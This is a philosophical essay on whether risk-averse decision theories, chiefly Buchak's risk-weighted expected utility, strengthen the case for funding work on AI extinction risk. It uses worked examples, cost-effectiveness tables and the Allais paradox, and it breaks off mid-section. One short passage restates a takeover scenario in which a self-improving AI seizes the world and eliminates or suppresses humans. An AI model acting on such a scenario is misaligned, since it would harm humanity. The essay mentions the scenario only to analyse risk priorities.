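# Whether Risk-Averse Decision Theories Favor Reducing AI Extinction Risk

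## The question and the risk-neutral case for preventing extinction

Many arguments for spending money on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing great harm, rest on the size of the future. If humanity survives, vast numbers of people may live good lives over millions of years, so even a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction has an enormous expected value. This reasoning assumes neutrality about risk. A risk-averse person prefers $100 for certain to an even chance of $50 or $150, although the gamble also averages $100. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of risk aversion, in someone who cares about total welfare, strengthens or weakens the argument, and by how much.

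Risk aversion sounds like a reason to guard against catastrophe. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the view that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future, and they remark that risk aversion "seems to strengthen" their case because the projects they favor mostly reduce catastrophic risks. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that because a long future might be miserable, a person who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may have to prefer an early end to humanity. Pettigrew remains agnostic about whether to accept this conclusion or reject one of the premises that lead to it. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) report anecdotal evidence that many people who want to do the most good prefer to fund poverty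 relief over work on existential risks, even where the latter has greater expected value, and that they often cite risk aversion as the reason.

### Totalism and expected utility

The standard argument combines a view about which outcomes are better with a rule for choosing under uncertainty. The view is totalism, on which an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare, counting everyone who ever lives. Lives worse than not existing reduce the sum, and a life has the same weight whether it begins this year or in a million years. The total is lower when a happy life never begins, as it is when someone dies early. Many people find this hard to believe. On a person-affecting view, nobody is worse off because the generations after extinction never exist, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case for preventing extinction in particular may depend on rejecting such views.

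The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Rethink Priorities' report *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* illustrates the rule with a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The expected values are 9.9 and 12 lives, so an expected-utility maximizer chooses the second option, even though it will very probably save nobody.

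Someone can be a totalist without following this rule. Totalism ranks outcomes, but someone who does not know which outcome will occur also needs a principle for ranking gambles. Pettigrew makes this point against longtermists, arguing that their ethics specifies the ends of moral action but not how to choose the means. A risk-neutral totalist uses expected utility theory and so ranks options by expected total welfare.

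### The value of a small reduction in risk

Derek Parfit gave the argument its best-known starting point in a passage of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that Bostrom quotes at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilization has existed for only a few thousand.

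*Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022), an earlier version of Pettigrew's argument, gives rough figures for the comparison. Ten billion people alive at any given time for a billion years adds up to 10¹⁹ years of human life. The war that kills 99% of people reduces the population from 8 billion to 80 million, and if numbers recover within a thousand years, the loss is a little under 8 × 10¹² life-years. Killing the last 1% as well loses nearly all of the 10¹⁹, more than a million times as much.

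Bostrom used this reasoning to estimate the value of small reductions in extinction risk. If the Earth can sustain only a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. Bostrom regards 10¹⁶ as his most conservative figure because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including both raises the estimate to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

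None of this tells a donor what a reduction in risk costs, or what else the money could do. Greaves and MacAskill took antimalarial bednets as their benchmark for near-term good: about $4,000 saves a life, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. For AI they assumed at least a 0.1% chance, over the coming century, of a catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, and they judged that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of the cases in which it would otherwise happen. The absolute reduction is 0.001%, or 10⁻⁵, for the whole billion and 10⁻¹² for each $100. They then multiplied by three estimates of the expected number of future beings, and did similar sums for pandemics and asteroids. Their results, in lives saved or the equivalent per $100, were these:

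| Use of $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴ future beings) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Only AI safety beats bednets in every column, but it has the weakest evidence. The asteroid figures draw on impact frequencies, the cost of sky surveys, and some guesswork about deflection. Greaves and MacAskill say no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI safety, so they relied on surveys of expert opinion and their own judgment. They also worked out a skeptical case. If the future holds only 10¹⁴ beings, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that chance, then $100 saves the equivalent of 0.001 lives,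 which is less than bednets save. They find that combination of beliefs unreasonable. Slightly less extreme assumptions would still favor bednets, but even on the smallest estimate of the future's population, the AI figure is 4,000 times the bednet figure, so doubts about the inputs would have to lower it by at least that factor.

The argument also works only if the effects of a gift last. The consequences of most actions become unpredictable within a few generations, and their expected effects may fade toward zero. Greaves and MacAskill reply that extinction is persistent because humanity is very unlikely to evolve again, and that if humanity survives the next century, it may last a very long time. A small reduction in extinction risk would therefore have lasting expected effects.

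### Extinction and disempowerment

AI extinction risk is the probability that AI systems cause the death of every human. In the scenario Greaves and MacAskill take from earlier writers, an AI system of roughly human ability designs better versions of itself until it far surpasses humans. Resources and security would help it achieve almost any goal, so it would have an incentive to take over the world and "eliminate or permanently suppress" human beings.

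Elimination, meaning extinction, differs from suppression, or disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in large numbers, but permanently lose control of their civilization. Bostrom's term "existential risk" covers both, because it includes any threat of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes and their likelihood, also distinguishes existential risk from human extinction.

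A totalist has a particular reason to distinguish extinction from disempowerment. A disempowered humanity may have good lives or terrible ones, and total welfare depends on which. Even if every human died, the future might still contain welfare. Greaves and MacAskill point out that an AI in control might settle other star systems in pursuit of its goals, using an enormous workforce of other AI systems. If those systems have welfare, a totalist must count it. Their $100 figure for AI therefore covers any catastrophe as bad as extinction, including ones that people survive. The simplest form of the argument applies only to extinction in a strict sense, with no humans left and no successors whose welfare counts.

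### Two gifts

We can compare attitudes to risk by applying them to the same invented example. Humanity survives with probability 0.9, and survival leads to 10¹⁶ good lives, Bostrom's figure for the Earth alone. With probability 0.1, AI causes extinction in the strict sense, and history contains only 10¹⁰ lives. Each life counts as one unit of welfare. A donor chooses between two gifts of the same size. The safety gift lowers the probability of extinction by 10⁻¹², and the health gift saves one life in every outcome.

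| Option | Probability of survival | Total welfare if humanity survives | Total welfare if it goes extinct | Expected gain over no gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 0.9 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁰ | 0 |
| Safety gift | 0.9 + 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁰ | about 10,000 |
| Health gift | 0.9 | 10¹⁶ + 1 | 10¹⁰ + 1 | 1 |

With no gift, expected welfare is 0.9 × 10¹⁶ + 0.1 × 10¹⁰. The safety gift moves 10⁻¹² of probability from extinction to survival, and each unit of probability that moves is worth the difference between the two totals:

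10⁻¹² × (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁰) = 9,999.99.

The health gift adds exactly 1, whatever happens. Under risk-neutral totalism, the safety gift is therefore worth about 10,000 times as much, although it has a one in a trillion chance of changing the outcome. The gifts would be equally valuable if survival led to only about 10¹² lives, or if the safety gift lowered the risk by only about 10⁻¹⁶.

The donor's starting level of risk does not affect this result. The safety gift would still be worth 9,999.99 if the probability of survival were 0.5 or 0.99, because expected utility gives an equal increase in probability the same weight at any starting level. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility does not have this property, because an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability.

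The example favors the health gift more than the published estimates do. If saving a life costs $4,000, Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that giving the same amount to AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4 × 10⁻¹¹, forty times the reduction assumed above. However, the example leaves out the possibility of a long future in which vast numbers of beings live lives worse than not existing, as well as any lasting effects of the life that the health gift saves.

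### A dispute that does not involve risk aversion

Those lasting effects matter to Alexandrie and Eden (2023), who accept both totalism and expected utility. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, which became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025, they grant that most lives lie in the far future and that those lives are good. But they question the assumption in Parfit's comparison that the population recovers after the 99% war, because standard models of fertility do not guarantee this.

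Alexandrie and Eden divide the percentage of all present and future lives lost in a catastrophe by the percentage of present lives lost. If governments already spend to save as many present lives as they can, this ratio tracks how much good a philanthropist does by reducing the risk further. The ratio is 1 for extinction. It is below 1 for a smaller catastrophe if the population later catches up to where it would have been, in which case preventing extinction deserves priority. But if a disaster kills half the population and destroys half of the world's capital, each survivor has as much capital to work with as before, wages stay the same, and parents have no new economic reason to raise more children. The population then remains at half of what it would have been, and the ratio is again 1.

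Saving lives could have permanent effects by the same mechanism. A gift that raised the population by one part in 10¹⁰ forever would add a million lives in the example if humanity survives, far more than the safety gift's 10,000. It would cost more than a bednet because it would have to pay for each extra person's share of capital as well as for the life saved. Alexandrie and Eden also advise considerable caution about such estimates because they assume that the causes of population growth will stay stable far into the future. Their objection about population effects challenges only the claim that nothing else can compete with the safety gift, and doesn't change the figure of 10,000 lives.

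### Two objects of risk aversion

Risk aversion, by contrast, changes the rule that produced the figure of 10,000. It comes in two kinds. Someone who is risk-averse about the world dislikes variation in how good the world might turn out to be. Someone with difference-making risk aversion dislikes variation in how much their own act might improve the world compared with doing nothing.

In an interview published as *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Greaves distinguished between risk aversion about making a difference oneself and risk aversion about the value in the universe. She said people who want to be sure of making a difference themselves should stay away from work on extinction risk, since their contribution has only a minuscule chance of deciding the outcome. She expected people who are risk-averse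 about the value in the universe to favor this work more strongly than risk-neutral people do. She was less sure of this four years later, when she and her colleagues wrote that this second kind of risk aversion can either strengthen or weaken the case for the work.

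## How risk-weighted expected utility works

Risk aversion is a dislike of spread in the possible amounts of some good, such as money, lives or total welfare. The standard definition uses mean-preserving spreads, which move some probability from the middle of a gamble toward both extremes while keeping the average the same. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, starts from 4 units for certain. Moving 0.1 of the probability down to 3 and another 0.1 up to 5 is a mean-preserving spread. So is moving 0.2 down to 2 and 0.4 up to 5, because the average is still 4. A person is risk-averse in a good if they always prefer a gamble to a mean-preserving spread of it.

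### Flattening value and rank weighting

The definition describes a pattern of preference, which may arise because each extra unit of the good matters less than the one before. If the value of an amount is its square root, 50 units for certain have a value of 7.07, while an even chance of 25 or 75 units has an expected value of (5 + 8.66) / 2 = 6.83. Someone who maximizes expected utility with this function is risk-averse because the function flattens as the total rises. Orthodox decision theory attributes all rational risk aversion to functions with this shape, which economists call concave.

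Alternatively, a person may value every unit equally but practice rank weighting, which means giving extra weight to a gamble's worse results because they are worse than its other results. The orthodox theory doesn't allow this, because an expected-utility maximizer is indifferent between any two gambles with the same average utility.

A value function that flattens is plausible for money, since a second million does less for most people than the first. But flattening probably can't explain all the caution people show. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin as strong evidence that it can't. Rabin showed that if an expected-utility maximizer would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. A value function curved enough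 to explain caution about small bets therefore implies absurd caution about large ones.

### The formula

Buchak set out risk-weighted expected utility (REU) in the book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). The easiest way into it is to calculate ordinary expected utility in an unfamiliar way. In Buchak's example, a trip to the beach has utility 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The usual sum is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4. We can also build the total up from the bottom. The trip is certain to yield at least 2. It has a 0.8 chance of yielding at least 1 more, and a 0.4 chance of yielding a further 3 on top of that:

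2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.

REU keeps this second calculation but passes each probability through a risk function, r, before using it as a weight. If an option's possible utilities, from worst to best, are u₁, u₂, … uₙ, with probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

Each sum inside the brackets is the probability of doing at least this well. The risk function must equal 0 at probability 0 and 1 at probability 1, and it must never fall as the probability rises. Within those limits, Buchak holds, people may rationally differ. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, meaning that its curve steepens as p rises, levels of utility that the person reaches only in a small share of cases count for proportionally less. Buchak's running example is r(p) = p², which turns 0.8 into 0.64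 and 0.4 into 0.16. The beach trip is then worth

2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

To get the weight for each kind of weather, we take the transformed chance of doing at least as well as in that weather and subtract the transformed chance of doing better.

| Weather | Utility | Probability | Chance of at least this utility | That chance squared | Weight of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
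| Warm | 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Hot | 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Warm and hot weather are equally probable, but warm weather gets three times the weight because it ranks lower. The risk function r(p) = p² makes a gamble's REU equal to the average utility of the worse of two independent draws from it, because the chance that both draws reach some level is the square of the chance that a single draw does.

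Two properties of the formula matter for comparing gifts to charity. First, adding the same amount to every outcome's utility raises REU by that amount, since only the first term changes. Second, the effect of a given increase in probability can depend on the starting probability. For example, if r(p) = p² and a gamble has one good and one bad outcome, raising the chance of the good outcome from 0.1 to 0.11 adds 0.0021 to its weight, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.91 adds 0.0181, more than eight times as much.

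### What an exponent means

Most examples in this literature use risk functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ, where a larger exponent k means more aversion to risk. Pettigrew illustrates the exponent's effect with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from each new species however many she has already seen. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Expected utility favors the gamble, by 50 to 49. The REU of the gamble is 100 × r(0.5), so REU favors the sure 49 if r(0.5) is below 0.49, which is the case for any k above about 1.03.

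The table shows how many species for certain would be exactly as good as various chances of seeing 100 species and otherwise none.

| Exponent k | 80% chance of 100 | 50% chance of 100 | 10% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| 1.03 | 79.5 | 49 | 9.3 |
| 1.5 | 71.6 | 35.4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 64 | 25 | 1 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 12.5 | 0.1 |

Pettigrew's argument about extinction uses exponents from 1.5 upward, a level he calls moderate. An exponent of 2 is harder to regard as ordinary caution. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) note in *Risk writ large* that someone with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally would refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

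### The Allais choices

The best-known evidence that reasonable people depart from expected utility is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) presents them as a lottery with 100 tickets, one of which will be drawn.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
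| Near-sure million | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Long shot at $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Long shot at $1 million | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a nearly guaranteed $1 million because they don't want to risk leaving with nothing. Many of them also prefer a small chance of $5 million to a slightly larger chance of $1 million, because they will probably leave with nothing either way.

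No value function can produce both preferences under expected utility. Write v(0), v(1) and v(5) for the values of the three prizes. Preferring the sure million means that v(1) > 0.89 v(1) + 0.10 v(5) + 0.01 v(0), which simplifies to

0.11 v(1) > 0.10 v(5) + 0.01 v(0).

Preferring the long shot at $5 million means that 0.10 v(5) + 0.90 v(0) > 0.11 v(1) + 0.89 v(0), which simplifies to

0.10 v(5) + 0.01 v(0) > 0.11 v(1).

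The two results contradict each other whatever utilities we assign to the prizes, so making the value function flatter doesn't remove the contradiction. REU permits both preferences. For example, if r(p) = p² and the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the sure million has an REU of 1, compared with 0.9901 for the near-sure million. The long shot at $5 million has an REU of 0.02, compared with 0.0121 for the long shot at $1 million.

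Whether a person shows the Allais pattern depends on their utilities as well as their risk function. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) gives the condition for the pattern as a convex risk function and a ratio between the two prizes' values that falls within a certain range. For r(p) = p², the gain from $5 million must be between 1.21 and 2.99 times the gain from $1 million. If the prizes were lives saved and each life counted equally, the ratio would be 5, and the exponent in the risk function would have to be above about 2.25 to produce the same pattern.

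A defender of expected utility can reply that our description of the prizes leaves out regret. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than getting nothing from a long shot, because you regret the choice. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, generalizes this reply and shows that expected utility can accommodate every preference that REU permits, if an outcome's value can depend on the gamble that led to it.

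Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, accepts that the construction works formally but doubts that its numbers mean anything. A gamble with utilities 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 has an REU of 4.14 under r(p) = p². Pettigrew's method revalues the outcomes at 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4 to get the same figure as an expected value, which gives the best outcome the lowest value. Subtracting 3 from all the original utilities should make no real difference, but it changes the revised values to 0, 2.2 and 1.2, so the worst outcome now has the lowest value. Buchak concludes that the revised values combine how much a person wants an outcome with how the person treats risk. This seems right, and it matters for a totalist, who already has a view about how good each outcome is and can't let that value vary with the gamble that produced the outcome.

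### Weighting outcomes by size

REU isn't the only alternative. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, object that it violates a principle called Betweenness: someone who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to letting chance decide between them. With r(p) = p², Sheila is indifferent between 25 species for certain and an even chance of 100 or none. If she tosses a coin to choose between these options, she has a one-quarter chance of 100 species, a one-half chance of 25 and a one-quarter chance of none. The REU of the toss is 0.5625 × 25 + 0.0625 × 75 = 18.75, so she values it less than either option, each of which she values at 25.

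Their alternative, weighted-linear utility, gives each outcome a weight that depends on how good it is in itself, whatever its rank in the gamble. If w(x) is the weight of an outcome of size x, a gamble's value is

[p₁w(x₁)x₁ + … + pₙw(xₙ)xₙ] / [p₁w(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)].

The result is an average in which larger outcomes can have smaller weights. It satisfies Betweenness, because mixing two gambles with the same weighted average yields that average again.

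Weighted-linear utility also allows attitudes to risk to change with the stakes. Suppose w(x) = 1 / (1 + x/50). An outcome of zero then has three times the weight of an outcome of 100, and an even chance of 100 species or none is worth 25, just as it is under r(p) = p². But an even chance of 2 species or none is worth 0.98, almost its average of 1. Under r(p) = p² it is worth only 0.5, because an REU maximizer with a linear value function discounts a gamble by the same proportion at every scale. Weighted-linear utility therefore better fits the many people who are relaxed about small bets and careful with large ones. When the outcomes are as large as humanity's whole future, the choice of w can matter a great deal.

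### Sure things and free information

People often violate expected utility theory, but that doesn't show that they are right to. The main argument against them relies on a condition called independence or, in another version, the sure-thing principle: if two options have the same result in some event, that event should make no difference to the choice between them. In the Allais lottery, tickets 1–89 pay $1 million under both of the first two gambles and nothing under both long shots. The two choices are identical on the remaining tickets, so someone who prefers the safer option in one and the riskier option in the other is responding to tickets that can't favor either option.

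Buchak replies that the covered column does provide a reason. When we include it, the sure million has a far higher minimum than its rival, whereas the two long shots have the same minimum. A gamble's minimum depends on the whole gamble, so we can't see it by looking at one column at a time. At least some people find this reasoning compelling on reflection. In a 1968 experiment that Buchak cites, about 40% of subjects made the Allais choices, but 80% picked the reasoning behind those choices as more logical when they saw the arguments for both sides. In a second experiment, which presented the arguments differently, only 50% did. So intuition doesn't clearly favor either the sure-thing principle or REU.

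Critics have therefore looked for situations in which REU maximizers damage their own interests. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) defends independence in this way, and the philosopher Briggs has made an argument about free information. Consider a person with r(p) = p² and the utilities 0, 1 and 2, who prefers the sure million to the near-sure million by 1 to 0.9901. Before choosing, this person can learn for free whether the winning ticket is among the last eleven. If it isn't, both gambles pay the same. If it is, the choice is between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The 10/11 chance has an REU of (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, compared with 1 for the sure million, so the person will take the gamble.

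Anyone who foresees this knows that looking at the information amounts to choosing the near-sure million, which seems worse now. So the person refuses to look, even for a bonus of up to 0.0099 units of utility. Yet taking the bonus, looking, and sticking with the sure million would have been better whatever ticket came up. An expected-utility maximizer never has this problem, because free information can't lower the expected utility of a choice.

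Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a plan when another available plan would turn out better whatever happens, but denies that REU maximizers must do this. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, so they take the bonus, look and keep the sure million. A sophisticated chooser treats their later choices as facts to predict, much like another person's choices. The better plan isn't available to this chooser because they can never choose the whole plan at once. The outcome resembles a game in which two players respond sensibly to each other and both end up worse off than they could have been, though neither is irrational.

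Both versions of the reply have a drawback. The resolute chooser must turn down a gamble that looks better at the time to follow an earlier preference. The sophisticated chooser must accept that people can be rational at every moment and still pay to stay ignorant. Someone who finds both drawbacks unacceptable has a good reason to keep expected utility.

### Finely described outcomes

Thoma and Weisberg raise a different problem. In expected utility theory, we can replace several outcomes with their average value without affecting the result. REU doesn't allow this. A gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 has an REU of 5/9 under r(p) = p². If we combine the two lower outcomes into one and give it their own risk-weighted value, 1/4, the REU of the whole gamble falls to 4/9. Buchak accepts that we must therefore apply the theory to outcomes that specify everything the person cares about.

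But even a sure million doesn't guarantee a good life, since a millionaire may still fall ill or lose everything. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible utilities, centered on 0, 1 and 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Under r(p) = p², the near-sure million now beats the sure million, by 0.900 to 0.887, and the Allais pattern disappears. None of the exponents they tried from 1 to 10 restored it. The pattern returned at a standard deviation of 0.1 with exponents between about 2.05 and 2.9, but a spread that narrow assumes it is nearly certain that no misfortune could cancel out the benefit of a million dollars.

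Buchak's first answer is that the curves should be skewed, because a million dollars makes a good life likely but leaves a small chance of a bad one. With suitable tails and a smaller gap between the prizes, the pattern returns at a width of 0.17. However, 0.17 is the curve's scale before skewing, and skewing narrows the curve. The actual standard deviation is about 0.106, barely above the 0.1 that Buchak agrees is too small. Buchak's second answer is that people take thought experiments at face value and treat the million as a final good. REU then captures sound reasoning about an idealized choice, even if people misapply that reasoning to messier real choices.

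This second answer is more convincing. It preserves REU as an account of what risk-averse reasoning is, but gives up much of the claim that REU vindicates ordinary cautious decisions. The objection also affects how a totalist should calculate REU. For a totalist, the outcomes that matter are complete histories of the world, each with its own total welfare, so any calculation that treats "humanity survives" as a single outcome may give the wrong REU, even if the average welfare it uses is correct.

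### Long runs of bets

People also make many risky choices over a lifetime, and good and bad luck tend to cancel out. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that, on common assumptions about choice over time, rational agents should evaluate whole courses of action, and that REU then recommends almost the same choices as expected utility.

For example, suppose Sheila makes many trips, the migration has an independent even chance of happening each time, and she applies r(p) = p² to her lifetime total. For one trip, the risky reserve is worth 25 species. Over 10 trips it is worth about 41 per trip, over 100 trips about 47, and after roughly 800 trips it overtakes the safe reserve's 49. If she applies r to each trip separately, she always chooses the safe reserve. Buchak's sophisticated chooser might do that, reasoning that nobody ever chooses a whole life at once. Thoma replies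 that this flexibility undermines the claim that REU describes a steady attitude to risk, since the same person would look cautious or bold depending on how we group the choices.

But the averaging depends on the bets being independent. If one migration decided the result of every trip, the risky reserve would be worth 25 species per trip however many trips Sheila made. Human extinction is much more like that single migration. It happens once or not at all, and the payoff of every project to prevent it depends on that same event. Thoma's argument is strong against using REU for a career of small, unrelated grants, but considerably weaker when one event dominates the total.

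### Why totalism does not settle the rule

Totalism ranks outcomes but not gambles, and none of these arguments is about what makes an outcome good. Expected utility and REU use the same welfare totals and differ only in how much weight they give to a chance of a better history. A totalist therefore needs a further premise, such as independence, to arrive at expected utility.

Totalism requires applying the risk function r to total welfare, not to each person's prospects. Mogensen imagines two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have r(p) = p² and the Allais preferences. Under one policy, Afryea gets the near-sure million and Beom-seok the long shot at $1 million. Under another, Afryea gets the sure million and Beom-seok the long shot at $5 million. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, their individual REUs add up to 1.0022 under the first policy and 1.02 under the second, and each of them prefers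 the second. Yet total welfare is the same under both policies for every ticket: 3 for tickets 90–99 and 1 for all the others. Someone who cares only about how good the outcome is must therefore be indifferent between the policies, which rules out ranking them by the sum of individual REUs. The problem doesn't arise with expected utility, because adding up individual expected utilities and taking the expectation of total welfare both give 1.2 for each policy. Whether respect for other people's attitudes to risk should override that indifference is a separate moral question.

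Totalism also has different implications for the two sources of risk aversion. Its basic claim, that more total welfare is better, is compatible with a value function that flattens. Many totalists also believe that each additional happy life adds as much value as the last, however many there already are. This stronger view rules out a flattening function, which would give later lives less value. But it is compatible with rank weighting, so these totalists can still be risk-averse about the world.

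## When aversion to bad outcomes for the world favors preventing extinction

In the example of the two gifts, extinction is the worst outcome, because history then contains 10¹⁰ good lives instead of 10¹⁶. The example leaves out a long miserable future, which would be worse still. A totalist who gives extra weight to worse outcomes will usually value the safety gift more than a risk-neutral totalist does.

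### The value of a small shift in probability

With only two outcomes, REU takes a simple form. If p is the probability of survival, the world without any gift is worth

10¹⁰ + r(p) × (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁰).

The safety gift raises p by a tiny amount, δ. Over so short a distance the curve of r is practically a straight line, so r(p) rises by δ times the slope of the curve at p. The usual symbol for that slope is r′(p). The gift therefore adds

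δ × r′(p) × (welfare with survival − welfare with extinction).

The risk-neutral value of the gift is the same product without the slope, so risk weighting multiplies that value by the slope. For r(p) = p², the slope is 2p, which is 1.8 when the probability of survival is 0.9. The safety gift is then worth 1.8 × 9,999.99, or about 18,000 lives. The health gift is still worth 1 because it adds one life to every outcome.

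The extra 8,000 lives come from making the outcome less uncertain. With two outcomes and r(p) = p², where p is the probability of survival, REU equals expected welfare minus a penalty of p(1 − p) times the gap between the outcomes. The penalty is largest when survival and extinction are equally likely, and it disappears when either is certain. Raising the probability of survival from 0.9 therefore shrinks the penalty, but raising it from 0.3 brings the world closer to an even chance and increases the penalty, so a risk-averse totalist then values the gift at less than its expected value.

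The table gives the multiplier for three risk functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ.

| Probability of survival | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 2 | Exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.49 | 1.98 | 2.94 |
| 0.9 | 1.42 | 1.8 | 2.43 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

The multiplier falls below 1 when the probability of survival drops below 0.44 for an exponent of 1.5, 0.5 for an exponent of 2, and 0.58 for an exponent of 3. Greaves, speaking to Wiblin and Harris, expected risk aversion about the world to favor preventing extinction. That is right for anyone who thinks survival is likely, but wrong for someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. If survival has only a 10% chance, an exponent of 2 cuts the value of the safety gift from 10,000 lives to 2,000, which is still far more than the 1 life from the health gift.

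The multiplier depends on how likely survival is, so a gift isn't penalized for raising that probability only slightly. A gift that raises it by 10⁻¹² gets a multiplier of 1.8, and a vast program that raises it by 10⁻³ gets 1.801. A billion of the small gifts are therefore worth about a billion times as much as one. A donor who applied the risk function to the one-in-a-trillion chance of changing the outcome would be judging the gift by the difference it makes, which is the other kind of risk aversion.

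### Insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak reaches a similar verdict by comparing three kinds of program. A steady increase program, such as distributing bednets, reliably does a little good. Existential insurance, such as a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons or advocacy for precautions against pandemics, lowers the small probability of something terrible. An existential lottery ticket, such as the colonization of Mars, raises the small probability of something wonderful.

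To isolate the effect of risk attitudes, Buchak gives the programs equal expected utility. The bad event has a utility of −100, the good event 100, and the neutral event 0. Insurance lowers the probability of the bad event by 0.01, the lottery ticket raises the probability of the good event by 0.01, and the steady program adds slightly more than 1 unit in the neutral event. If the good and bad events each start with a probability of 0.1, and r(p) = p², the results are these:

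| Program | Effect | Gain in expected utility | Gain in REU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | Bad event falls from 0.1 to 0.09 | 1 | 1.81 |
| Steady increase | Neutral event improves from 0 to 1.25 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Existential lottery ticket | Good event rises from 0.1 to 0.11 | 1 | 0.21 |

The ranking doesn't depend on these probabilities or on REU. The steady program is a mean-preserving spread of the insurance, and the lottery ticket is a mean-preserving spread of the steady program. Anyone who dislikes spread in utility will therefore rank the insurance first and the lottery ticket last, and anyone who likes spread will reverse that order. Buchak concludes that when the averages are equal, the steady program is never the best choice for someone who is risk-averse or risk-seeking. Donors who choose bednets over nuclear disarmament because they are risk-averse about the world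 are therefore mistaken, unless they also think bednets do more good on average or they dislike unknown probabilities.

Buchak notes one exception. Suppose the alternative to the insurance is a program that adds exactly 1 unit in every outcome, including nuclear war. A person who cares only about the worst case will choose the program, because it makes nuclear war less bad, while the insurance only makes it less likely.

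Comparing the two gifts shows how extreme this person must be. With a 0.9 probability of survival, raising the exponent k in r(p) = pᵏ increases the safety gift's multiplier until it peaks at about 3.9, when k is about 9.5. The multiplier then falls, and the health gift overtakes the safety gift when k reaches about 135. With that exponent, the birdwatcher Sheila would give up a 99% chance of seeing 100 new species to be sure of seeing 26.

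### Uncertainty about how good survival would be

Safety work counts as insurance only if survival is the normal course of events. Even then, part of its value can resemble that of a lottery ticket, because the future of a surviving humanity might be modestly good or extremely good. Treating survival as a single outcome ignores this variation and can distort the risk-weighted expected utility (REU) of safety work.

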